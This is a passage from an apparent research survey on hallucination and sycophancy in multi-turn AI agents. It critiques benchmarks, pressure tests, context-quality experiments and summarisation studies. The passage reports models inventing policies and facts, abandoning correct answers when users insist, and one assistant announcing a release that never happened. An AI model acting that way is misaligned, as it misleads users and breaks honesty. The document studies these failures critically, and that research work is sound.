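*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring invention in ordinary dialogue. It contains 801 questions on medicine, finance and law that need a paragraph-long answer. Each model answered every question twice, once without any earlier dialogue and once at the end of a dialogue of two to five turns. The earlier questions led up to the last one without giving away its answer, and the model wrote its own replies to them. The final question was the same both times, so its difficulty didn't change.

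A language model then split each final answer into separate statements, and a second model compared them with a reference answer. The factual score combines the share of statements that the reference supports with the share of required facts that the answer covers. The hallucination score does the same for contradictions. Both scores run from 0 to 100. After a dialogue, most models had a lower factual score and a higher hallucination score, but the size of the changes varied greatly.

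| Model and test | Factual score, alone | Factual score, after dialogue | Hallucination score, alone | Hallucination score, after dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.0 | 21.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.7 | 17.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical questions | 22.0 | 20.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with retrieved documents | 42.9 | 43.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The factual and hallucination scores don't always move together. On medical questions, Qwen gave less of the required information after a dialogue but contradicted the reference slightly less. When it retrieved documents at every turn, its factual score no longer fell, but its hallucination score was still a little higher than for the single question. A report that models "get worse" in dialogue could refer to either score, and a loss of accuracy may be due entirely to omissions.

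Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The automatic comparison agreed with human labels fairly well (F1 of 83.6 out of 100), but its mistakes could easily account for a change of 0.1 or 0.2 points. The hallucination score also misses made-up claims that the reference doesn't address. If a model invents a side effect and the reference doesn't mention any, the claim counts as neutral.

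Neither score changed steadily with the number of turns, although models used more and more words for each correct fact. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's own faulty replies cause the decline, rather than the conversation's length. When they replaced the weaker models' earlier replies with those of GPT-4o, a better model, the weaker models gave more factual final answers and contradicted the reference less.

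That swap shows that the content of the history matters, but it changes more than the number of errors. GPT-4o's replies may also have contained useful facts that the weaker model didn't know, and GPT-4o was among the most concise models in the test, so its history was probably shorter. A cleaner comparison would correct only the false statements in the weaker model's own replies.

### Accuracy can fall without any invention

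*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of three tasks: keeping an answer to five sentences, choosing the right tool for a request, and extracting the date, time and party size of a restaurant booking. In the multi-turn versions, the user changed the subject, mixed several requests or revised the booking.

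Averaged over nine models, accuracy fell from 76% to 40% for the sentence limit, from almost 100% to 76% for tools, and from 98% to 92% for bookings. These losses are large, but few involve invention. A 13-sentence account of the Byzantine Empire breaks the limit even if every sentence is true, and an agent that chooses the stock tool for a weather question has made no false claim. A wrong booking time comes closest to invention, because an agent that confirmed it would misreport what the user asked for.

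Even among the booking errors, a few answers could be mislabelled, because an automatic process assigned the labels and people checked only a sample. In one published example, the user wants a table at 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, but the paper lists 6 pm as the correct answer and the model's 7 pm as the error. The two entries may have been swapped only in the printed example.

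Myung argues that conversation length is not the main cause of broken sentence limits, but the accuracy cited as evidence, 96% at ten turns, is for tool selection in the detailed results. Accuracy on the sentence limit was 40% at five turns and between 15% and 38% at the other lengths, which doesn't rule out an effect of length. The evidence is stronger for tool selection, where accuracy showed no trend between six and 15 turns but fell from 98% when the conversation involved two tools to 64% when it involved five. Mixed requests seem to have reduced tool selection accuracy more than extra turns did.

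### Chains in which the score falls

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues report the opposite trend. They passed a question through a chain of two or three models. Each model received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The hallucination score runs from 0 to 1 and combines a comparison with reference facts and a judge model's assessment, so 0.272 does not mean that 27% of claims were invented.

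Much of the fall in the score may come from which model gave each answer. GPT-5.3's average over the whole experiment equals the average for first answers, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for third answers. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third. A chain that ends with a more cautious model would show a falling score even if the earlier answers had no effect on that model.

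A separate comparison of six orders helps to distinguish the two. Chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, so the last model clearly matters. But GPT-5.3 scored lower when it went last than when it went first, where it averaged about 0.42, so some of the improvement probably comes from reading earlier answers.

Some of the drop in the hallucination score also comes from saying less. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one answer to the next, the later model corrected 35% of them and made another 19% less misleading. It deleted 11% and wrongly altered or removed a further 4% that had been accurate. These deletions and wrong changes may explain why accuracy fell along with the hallucination score.

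A chain of this kind is more like editing than conversation. Every model works on the same question and can revise the previous answer, whereas a support agent's next turn usually brings a new question, and nothing prompts the agent to reconsider the fee it invented earlier. The result is evidence that errors in the context don't always multiply, but it doesn't show that agents invent less as a dialogue goes on.

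### Four changes at once

In an ordinary conversation, the turn number, the length of the context, the number of earlier errors and the difficulty of the question all change together, so a rising hallucination rate doesn't by itself show which of them is responsible. Roig found that fabrication usually increases with document length, so length is a plausible cause even when an agent has made no earlier errors. *HALLUHARD* lets all four vary. *KnowMT-Bench* keeps the question fixed but changes the other three, and the adding task changes only the number of earlier errors.

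The best fix depends on the cause. If length is the cause, a developer might shorten the context. If earlier errors are the cause, catching them early would help more. If later questions are harder, neither change would help much.

Three turns are also too few to predict an agent's hallucination rate at turn 50. Suppose the rate is 40% in turn 1, 42% in turn 2 and 44% in turn 3. A straight line through these points reaches an impossible 138% at turn 50, so the rise must slow down, but the three points fit a rise that levels off at turn 5 as well as one that continues to turn 25. A long conversation also brings changes that a short one doesn't. The agent's own replies may take up most of the context, the user may return to a subject after 30 turns, and the software may drop or summarise the earliest messages.

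Longer tests don't fill this gap. Sinha and colleagues ran tests of up to 100 turns, but on sums, and Myung tested dialogues of up to 16 turns without scoring invention. The saved verdicts from Bousetouane's 25-turn conversations could be used to plot a turn-by-turn curve, but a peak at turn 18 might only mean that the planner put its hardest question there. Shuffling the order of the challenges across many conversations would reduce this problem.

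### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would ask exactly the same question after different conversation histories. The earlier question about the ear-pad warranty, which the shop's handbook doesn't answer, would work well. The tester would write the histories in advance, give them all the same number of turns and words, and let the agent produce only the final reply.

| History before the warranty question | Compare with | What a higher fabrication rate would suggest |
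|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Accurate exchanges about the shop | No history | Turn number or length raises invention |
| Accurate exchanges about cooking | Accurate exchanges about the shop | Irrelevant material raises invention |
| The shop exchanges with one invented fee | Accurate exchanges about the shop | An earlier error raises invention |

The tester could separate the effects of turn number and length by dividing the same amount of text into five long exchanges or 50 short ones. The planted fee should be unrelated to warranties, since the agent could otherwise copy it. Another version could include an invented warranty for the headphones in the history. If the invented warranty raised the hallucination rate and the fee didn't, agents would be drawing on related errors rather than becoming less careful in general.

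Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, show that this kind of control is practical. They saved 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value during a task, edited only the history, and let two other models continue from each version. In one version they added a note that pointed out the mistake, and in another a note of matched length with no useful information. The models got 50% of the next few values right with the unedited history, 51% with the uninformative note and 66% with the informative one, so adding a message made little difference by itself.

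The results also suggest keeping the planted fee out of the order system. Rewriting the history to look clean made the models do worse when the wrong value was still in place, so an error in both the conversation and the system would mix two effects.

The histories should be written in the tested agent's own style, because a model might treat replies in an unfamiliar style differently. The tester could start with the agent's real replies, check them against the handbook and change only what the condition requires. Comparing natural conversations with and without errors would be easier but less reliable, because the ones with errors probably include harder questions.

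The test would need histories of perhaps 3, 10, 25 and 50 turns. Three kinds of history at each length, plus one condition with no history, make 13 conditions. At the earlier estimate of about 430 replies per condition, the test would need roughly 5,600 replies. It would also need some answerable questions to catch agents that refuse everything.

Even if planted errors clearly raised the fabrication rate, that would not show how much the rate rises in ordinary use, which also depends on how often such errors occur. Suppose an earlier error doubles the fabrication rate from 5% to 10%, and one conversation in five contains such an error by turn 10. The average rate at turn 10 would then be only 6%, because the other four conversations would still be at 5%.

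## Does pressure from the user change what is measured?

In those experiments, the planted errors were in the agent's own replies. A user can also introduce errors, by misremembering a policy or insisting on something false. The simulated user in *HALLUHARD* asks follow-up questions and trusts the answers, while the one in ProofAgent Harness uses urgency and false premises to try to cause mistakes. Both tests produce hallucination results, but they may not measure the same property.

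### Inventing, accepting and giving in

Suppose the shop's handbook allows returns for 30 days and mentions no warranty on ear pads. If the customer asks whether the pads have a warranty and the agent replies "two years", it has invented a fact that she didn't suggest. If she asks how to claim under the two-year warranty and the agent explains the procedure, it has accepted a false premise. The agent might also tell her correctly that she has 30 days, then apologise and agree when she insists on 60. Giving up a correct answer when challenged is a form of sycophancy, a word researchers also use more loosely for telling users what they want to hear.

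All of these are hallucinations under the definition used here, because each time the agent states something that the handbook doesn't support. Neither the customer's messages nor the agent's own earlier statements can support a claim about the shop's policies, though the customer is a good source on what she ordered.

Inventing a warranty and agreeing to 60 days probably have different causes, because the agent doesn't have the answer in the first case but had it a turn earlier in the second. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, GPT-4o could match the brand and generic names of common drugs almost perfectly, yet it complied with all 50 requests to write messages that treated the two names as different medicines. With permission to refuse in the prompt, it rejected 31 of the 50.

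The denominators differ too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures sycophancy only on questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the answer options are swapped. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion from the user changes the model's answer. A model that invents half of its answers could therefore have a sycophancy rate of zero.

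### False statements in the question, the history and the sources

In *MisinfoBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models false statements in several positions. They wrote 1,000 misleading questions, such as how elephants use electricity to stun their prey, and paired each with a misleading answer. They also paired 1,000 ordinary questions with made-up answers. For the dialogue tasks, they inserted this material into conversations from Stack Overflow and Academia Stack Exchange, which averaged about 20 turns. GPT-4o judged every reply three times, and a reply failed if any verdict was negative.

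The table shows pass rates, in percent, for five of the seven tasks.

| What the model receives | What it must do | Mean of 16 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading question alone | Spot the false premise | 77.1 | 100 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| A misleading question after misleading answers in a dialogue | Spot the false premise | 40.2 | 95.1 | 85.2 | 37.9 |
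| A valid question after misleading answers in a dialogue | Answer truthfully | 40.0 | 95.6 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| A misleading question, with false material and an order to use it | Refuse and explain | 19.4 | 23.7 | 60.0 | 0 |
| A valid question, with false material and an order to use it | Answer truthfully | 9.1 | 10.5 | 31.6 | 19.1 |

Moving the misleading question into a dialogue nearly halved the average pass rate, though GPT-4o's barely changed. The false answers only appear in the dialogue history and nobody insists on them, so this result doesn't show how models respond to an argumentative user. The 40% figure for valid questions has no baseline, because all seven tasks include false material. Some of the models may not have known the answers even without it.

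In the published scores, models rank in a similar order on misleading questions asked alone and in dialogue, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 means the same order, 0 unrelated orders and −1 reversed orders). The correlation between misleading questions alone and those with false material to use is about −0.35. With 16 models, this could be chance, and it doesn't suggest that the two tasks measure one ability. Four Llama and Qwen models spotted more than 90% of the false premises when they got the question alone and none when the prompt ordered them to use the false material.

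The tasks in which the model is ordered to use false material partly measure obedience, which isn't always a fault. In the earlier example of the Olympics on Mars, Yang and colleagues would reward a model for answering "Paris", but Bang and colleagues count that answer as a hallucination. A support agent that overrode its handbook whenever it conflicted with its training data would do its job badly, even though it would score well on Yang and colleagues' test.

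### Medical dialogues rewritten as traps

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical benchmark of 4,695 samples with 20,288 scoring criteria, which a panel of 60 physicians reviewed. One part consists of questions about clinical case reports, and the other consists of dialogues.

The dialogues come from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 realistic medical conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote both the user's and the assistant's turns to lead towards a false conclusion, then added a final question as bait. The model under test writes the next reply. In one original conversation, a user reports severe chest pains and sweating, and the assistant tells him to call emergency services. In the rewritten version, the assistant blames stress or fatigue and suggests resting at home, and the user asks how best to rest. The 14 kinds of trap also include invented drugs, nonexistent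 guidelines, wrong dosages and outdated treatments.

The man with chest pains trusts bad advice that appears to come from the model itself, and he doesn't argue. The model has to contradict its own supposed earlier reply as well as his plan, so the test is closer to the planted histories in the previous section than to a dispute with a user.

The hallucination rate is the share of scoring criteria that a model's replies fail.

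| Model | Dialogues | Case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% (implied by its combined rate) |

Some criteria penalise a reply for leaving something out. One case-report question is about an invented tumour index, and one of its criteria requires the reply to discuss kidney function. A reply that rejected the index but didn't mention the kidneys would fail that criterion without inventing anything. The rates therefore include omissions as well as inventions, so Llama's 79.3% isn't the share of its writing that was made up.

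GPT-4.1 tied for second in the dialogues but came fifth on the case reports, so even two sets of traps from one benchmark can rank models differently. Gemini also wrote the traps and DeepSeek also served as the judge, which may have affected their rankings. Neither part of the benchmark includes a version without traps. Running the original HealthBench conversations alongside the rewritten ones would show how much of each rate the traps cause.

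### When the user argues

A study in *Scientific Reports*, publicised by University of Arizona News in September 2026, tested seven models in long conversations, the newest of them DeepSeek-R1. The researchers repeated false statements, argued with increasing force and gave the models a second chance to correct their errors. GPT-3.5 was the most prone to reaffirming the false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some models swung between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call reverberation. A test that stopped after one challenge could record such a model as either accepting or rejecting the statement.

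The university's account ranks the models but includes few rates and omits the number of trials, so the gaps between models could be large or trivial. DeepSeek ranked as most persuadable mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret. Its rank may therefore reflect the scoring more than how readily it changes its answers.

Four of the models, including GPT-4o, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. A model that changed every answer on request would also correct all its errors, so a useful test has to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones.

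*Performance of the Large Language Models* challenged four models over three rounds on their answers to 237 questions from China's nursing licence exam. GPT-4o abandoned 41 correct answers, corrected 18 wrong ones and finished with 143 correct. These figures imply that it started with 166 right and 71 wrong, so it gave up about 25% of its correct answers and fixed about the same share of its wrong ones. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V3 gave up 20% of its correct answers and fixed 38% of its wrong ones.

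Newer models resist simple insistence much better. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 unmodified models on ten patient records. For example, if a record listed the patient under Medicine, the user claimed it was Endocrinology. The pressure rose over five levels, from a bare contradiction to a claim that a named doctor had verified the change. In the sycophancy test, 11 of the 14 open models never held out at the last level. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and o4-mini held out in at least eight of ten cases at every level, and usually in all ten.

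A separate set of prompts tested whether the models would confirm unsupported claims, which Tripathi and colleagues call hallucination. Under the mildest pressure, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 passed all ten sycophancy cases but only two of the hallucination cases, while Gemma 3 12B passed one sycophancy case and seven hallucination cases. These gaps are wide enough to suggest that the two weaknesses can occur separately, although a gap of one or two would mean little with ten records. The leading models scored too close to perfect to show this pattern.

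The kind of pressure also matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, and found that appeals to authority worked better than social pressure in a single message but worse over several turns. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) compared how often models gave in to different kinds of pressure. The correlation was 0.80 for one pair of pressure types but −0.51 between authority and mimicry, so the models that gave in most to one of those two tended to give in less to the other. How models rank under pressure therefore depends on which kind the tester chose.

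### Twelve turns with a mistaken user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated conversations in which a user with a false belief looks for agreement over many turns. The simulated user became at least 99% sure of a false claim more often when the bot invented facts to suit the user's view than when it invented them regardless of that view. Two agents with the same hallucination rate could therefore do different amounts of harm.

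Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (2026), tested whether an intervention reduces this kind of agreement. They wrote nine personas and ran three 12-turn conversations with each, one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety framing, and one with no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, which did not see the intervention prompts, scored how far the agent endorsed unsupported beliefs in each of the 27 conversations, on a scale from −1 to 4.

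Periodic grounding lowered the mean score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73, *p* = 0.0078). The *p*-value comes from reversing the signs of the nine personas' differences in all 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. It equals 4/512, which is possible only if at most one persona's score rose. The direction is therefore consistent, although the sample is tiny.

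The pilot did not detect a difference between periodic grounding and the single framing. The estimate was −0.03 points (interval −0.20 to 0.18), so repeated grounding might have a small advantage or none. The masking was also incomplete. A simple classifier correctly identified the policy from the agent's replies 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, so the judges may have noticed the same clues.

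Nine invented people also can't represent users in general. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) covers a wider range, with 30 personas based on 40 sources about real cases. Liu and colleagues scored endorsement of beliefs and didn't test an untroubled user, so their result doesn't show whether pressure made the agent invent more.

### The same models with and without a false nudge

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the needed comparison by testing five models with and without pressure from the user. Each model wrote two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films, then marked its own and the other models' statements as true or false. Finally, a user told each model that his favourite scenes were the two false ones it had written.

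| Model | Correct when checking statements | Agreed with the false scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.8% | very rarely |
| GPT-5 | 92.7% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 90.6% | 64.6% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ in size. Grok and Gemini were less than a point apart when they checked statements and 47 points apart when the user was wrong. The rankings matched less closely on novels, where DeepSeek came second at checking statements if "I don't know" answers are left out, but it and Gemini were again the easiest to mislead. Neither column measures how often these models invent things for a cooperative user, partly because checking a statement is different from speaking unprompted.

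A related experiment shows why a pressure test also needs questions with true premises. Dutta and colleagues asked 12 models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, although only 11.6% of the films mention him. On average, the models confirmed such a scene in 41% of films, and in 53% after the user asked again. Claude Opus 4 did so in only 9%, but it confirmed the scene in only 30% of the films that do mention Hitler, so some of its apparent resistance was a tendency to deny what the user suggested even when it was true.

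### From a pressure score to ordinary use

Tests with only friendly users would have missed most of the difference between Grok and Gemini. Customers misremember policies, and a company would want to know before launch if its agent confirms whatever they say. Pressure also exposes weaknesses quickly.

The rate of failure under pressure depends heavily on which falsehoods the tester picks. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that every model tested rejected all 11 myths, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer. One of those models was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had agreed with 59% of its own false film scenes. Vaccine myths have well-known rebuttals, but few people have ever needed to deny a false film detail such as a minor character being locked in a room.

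Ordinary use also contains much less pressure than these tests. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and examined those in which people asked for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company says 9% of these included sycophantic behaviour. The share was higher for some subjects, at 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These are not hallucination rates, because the classifier also counted excessive praise and a lack of frankness.

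To estimate an agent's rate in use, a company needs the share of turns that contain a false premise or a challenge. If that share is *s*, the overall rate is

*s* × (rate under pressure) + (1 − *s*) × (rate without pressure)

Which of two agents has the lower overall hallucination rate can depend on how often users apply pressure, which tests with and without pressure do not measure. Suppose agent A invents something in 40% of pressured turns and 2% of others, while agent B does so in 10% and 3%. If 3% of turns involve pressure, both have an overall rate of about 3%, even though A's rate under pressure is four times B's. If 10% of turns involve pressure, A's overall rate is 5.8% and B's is 3.7%.

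### Ranking agents under both conditions

Ranking the same agents under both kinds of test would show whether the tests measure the same property. The comparison could reuse the shop's handbook. In the cooperative condition, the customer asks whether the ear pads have a warranty. In the false-premise condition, she asks how to claim under the two-year warranty. In a third condition, the agent correctly says that the handbook doesn't mention a warranty for the ear pads, and she insists that they have a two-year one. Everything else stays the same. Some of the premises should be true, to catch agents that reject every premise.

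Five models are too few for a firm answer, because two models swapping ranks can change the correlation a lot. With 20 agents, a rank correlation above about 0.45 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The tester should also run each condition twice with different questions. If an agent's rank varies as much between two cooperative runs as between a cooperative run and a pressured one, a low correlation shows only that the measurements are noisy. This could easily happen with the leading models, whose hallucination rates may all be close to zero.

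If the rankings agreed, a company could use the pressure test to choose an agent, though it would still need the formula above to predict a rate. If each ranking was stable but they disagreed, cooperative and pressured turns would need separate scores, because a single average over both would not show whether an agent makes things up or only goes along with its users.

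## Which parts of the context change how often agents invent?

A company controls most of what its agent reads, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, the handbook and how much of the conversation stays in view. It can't stop customers from misremembering a policy, but if one of the parts it controls strongly affects how often the agent invents information, changing that part would be far cheaper than training a better model.

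In his July 2026 experiment, Bousetouane kept the model fixed and changed the context. A panel of judge models graded each context from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, and the overall context score is the average across those criteria. The last three columns show the mean scores for the three kinds of context he compared.

| Criterion | What a high score requires | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
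| Role clarity | An explicit role, scope and goals | 5.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Guardrail coverage | Rules on refusing, escalating and handling private data | 2.7 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Instruction consistency | No conflicting instructions, or a stated order of precedence | 4.0 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Tool schema quality | Clear names, inputs, side effects and errors, and guidance on when to use each tool | 4.3 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
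| Grounding sufficiency | Enough reliable evidence for the claims the agent has to make | 5.8 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Injection hardening | Separation of trusted instructions from text that users, documents or tools supply | 3.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Token efficiency | Little repeated or useless text | 5.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Average | | 4.4 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

(An injection is text that tries to give the agent new orders, such as a line hidden in a web page.)

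### The same models in three contexts

The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and handled customer support, healthcare claims and legal contracts. The poor context described the role vaguely and gave few facts and little guidance on tools. The structured context added a clear role, precise tool descriptions and reference documents. The hardened context also had rules for refusing requests, passing cases to a person, treating outside text as untrusted and confirming risky actions. Bousetouane used his harness to run and score 100 conversations per domain, each with 25 turns, for a total of 7,500 turns.

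| Mean result | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination resistance (0–10) | 3.21 | 5.61 | 5.40 |
| Tool use (0–10) | 3.46 | 6.25 | 5.82 |
| Safety (0–10) | 3.15 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| Final score (0–10) | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Critical failures per conversation | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Context overhead per call, in tokens | 392 | 732 | 1,010 |

Replacing the poor context with the structured one raised hallucination resistance by 2.40 points and cut critical failures by two-thirds. It added only 340 tokens, about 250 words, to each call.

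Across the 300 conversations, grounding sufficiency correlated with hallucination resistance at *r* = 0.63, the highest of the seven correlations reported. The lowest was 0.40, between role clarity and task success.

Bousetouane concludes that context quality is a separate cause of failure that developers can measure in advance. The model stayed the same, so a better model can't explain the gains. The context score isn't used to calculate the behaviour scores, so the correlations between them aren't circular. Each criterion tracks the kind of failure he expected it to predict. A developer could therefore grade and repair a context before running long test conversations.

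The experiment shows that the context as a whole matters, because a gap of 2.40 points over so many conversations is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is much weaker evidence for singling out grounding.

### Why the correlation doesn't isolate grounding

The structured context improved the role, tools, documents and organisation together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. It would be odd to credit grounding in particular, since its score rose by 2.5 points, the smallest increase of the seven, while tool schema quality rose by 4.7. The scores for guardrails and injection hardening also rose, by 4.3 and 3.6 points, although the structured context had no explicit safety hardening. It may have contained some safety rules anyway, or the judges may have scored a tidy context higher on everything.

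The gap between the conditions could account for the whole correlation of 0.63. The figure combines that gap with any relationship inside each condition, and Bousetouane doesn't report the two separately. Suppose each condition had 100 conversations and grounding scores were identical within a condition, so that they couldn't predict hallucination resistance there. The overall correlation would still be 0.63 if hallucination resistance had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points within each condition, which is an ordinary spread on a ten-point scale.

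Across the three conditions, average scores for role clarity and tool schema quality follow hallucination resistance at least as closely as those for grounding do. Publishing the correlations within each condition would show whether grounding predicts hallucination resistance beyond the gap between conditions, and would need no new conversations.

With the added guardrails, hallucination resistance fell from 5.61 to 5.40. Assuming the same spread, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, so the drop could be due to chance. Bousetouane suggests that hardening makes agents more conservative and less able to complete tasks. That could explain the lower final score but not the drop in hallucination resistance, since more cautious agents should, if anything, invent less. Perhaps the new rules covered which requests to refuse but not what to say when the agents didn't know something.

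Judge models scored both the contexts and the conversations. Calculating the two scores separately doesn't remove a bias that affects both, such as a preference for well-organised material. The reference documents also change which claims count as supported. If an agent tells a customer that she has 30 days to return her headphones, the claim is supported only if the agent has the handbook. Adding the handbook could therefore improve the agent's score even if the agent said the same thing.

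The number of conversations also makes the evidence look broader than it is. With three domains and three conditions, the results may come from only nine contexts. ProofAI LLC, which developed the harness, supported the work.

A smaller test gives another reason to doubt the scores. Bousetouane had an agent write a policy runbook, a document of step-by-step procedures, in each of the three kinds of context. Hallucination resistance was 2.0 with the poor context and 10.0 with the other two, but the tool's detector found no unsupported claims in any condition. Either the detector missed inventions in the poor-context runbook, or the low score reflects something else, such as missing content. Checking that runbook claim by claim would show which explanation is correct.

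### Error logs, stale alerts and missing labels

Real failures can point to more specific causes. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord. Four of the incidents were fabrications, and Wu traces all of them to polluted context:

- A malformed character caused a request to fail. The software saved the error messages where the day's findings should have been, and a model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models.)
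- The software stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to change a security setting on their computer.
- A call to a language model failed during a weekly review. A backup script sent leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that the model had written it.
- A model received a list of research papers with no explanation of why they were there. It inferred that the user's own project must have launched and announced a release that had never happened.

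The backup script produced its false review without a language model, so that case shows how the surrounding software can give a user false information, not how bad context affects a model. In the last case, everything in the context was true, and the only fault was a missing label. "Polluted context" therefore covers several faults that need different fixes.

Wu's first remedy is to clean the inputs. Error messages now go to a separate channel so that no job can read them as data, and a program removes alerts from the chat history before the model reads it. The second is to label each source with one of five credibility levels when it enters the context. The instructions also forbid the model to invent information, and the strictest version lists phrases from past fabrications.

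In one job, the patterns these remedies targeted, such as long causal chains and claims that something "therefore" had to be true, fell by 53% to 92%. These figures don't measure invention directly, because a causal chain can be well supported and a model can invent things in other words. The system also received several remedies, with no comparison group, so the figures don't show which one helped. Wu acknowledges that the incidents come from a single system and that its two operators, one human and one AI model, classified them without outside annotators.

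### Labels that state a conclusion

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested source labels under controlled conditions in *LaunderBench*. They wrote sets of five web pages about fictional subjects. The pages in each set repeat the same claim, such as a founding date of 1204, but all depend on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Twelve models answered questions from 100 such sets.

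GPT-4o-mini presented the figure as established in 96% of cases, and six other models did so in 29% to 74%. The remaining five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%. When one page had an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source, no model presented it as established in more than 4% of cases.

Giving models a map of which page cited which helped much less than giving them a verdict on the evidence. The model that had done worst still presented the fact as established in 22 of 30 cases with the map, but in none with the verdict. When one model hands its work to another, it also has to pass on the verdict. GPT-4o correctly judged 97 of the 100 weak cases, but when the next step received only its written summary, 76 answers treated the fact as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that number to three.

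Jiao and colleagues don't call this failure hallucination, because the fact appears in the pages and may be true. An answer that describes the fact as "widely documented" still misstates the evidence. For the shop's agent, the result suggests that a label such as "unconfirmed, not shop policy" would help more than a link to the original source. The label has to be correct, though, since a model that relies on labels would probably rely on a wrong one too.

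### Replacing the transcript with a record

A developer can replace the conversation history with a short record of what matters instead of cleaning it. *A State-Update Prompting Strategy for Efficient and Robust Multi-Turn Dialogue* (Liu, 2025) applies this to questions whose evidence arrives over several turns. In the first turn, the model receives the question and a passage, and it lists the sentences that help answer the question. It puts the list between two markers, and a program extracts it. In the next turn, the model receives the question, a new passage and the saved sentences under the heading "Previously selected", and returns an updated list. It never sees the earlier passages or its full replies again.

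The table shows the results for five-turn dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored how well the Qwen2.5 models chose evidence and answered the questions.

| What the model receives | Evidence score | Answer score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 5.21 | 6.33 | 6,707 |
| Saved record instead of the history | 6.91 | 7.22 | 2,721 |
| Saved record and full history | 6.71 | 6.41 | 6,526 |
| Neither | 3.74 | 4.68 | 2,514 |

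The record accounted for most of the improvement in choosing evidence. Removing the old history had little effect on the evidence score, but it raised the answer score and cut the number of tokens by more than half.

None of these measures counts inventions. A model could save a sentence that appears in no passage, and that sentence would then return as evidence in every later turn, when the passage that could show it was invented is no longer in the context. A program could count such cases by checking whether each saved sentence matches the text of a passage. In the headphones dialogue, a record that said "return fee: $10" would repeat the invented fee in later turns. Limiting the record to handbook quotations and tool outputs would keep the fee out.

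### Summaries and earlier replies

According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents use a language model to summarise the conversation once it becomes too long, and replace the original with the summary. OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows users a warning that repeated summaries can make it less accurate.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote during simulated app tasks. Another model checked the 26,881 entries in these summaries and found no source for 17.9% of them in a tool's output or the previous summary. The unsourced share was 3.4% for exact identifiers and 67.7% for open to-dos.

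Those percentages overstate invention, partly because to-dos are plans rather than factual claims. The checker also didn't count the user's instructions as a source, so an accurate restatement of a request could fail. The failed runs are more informative. In 29 of the 35, the failing action carried out a specific summary entry. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and three contradicted a tool output.

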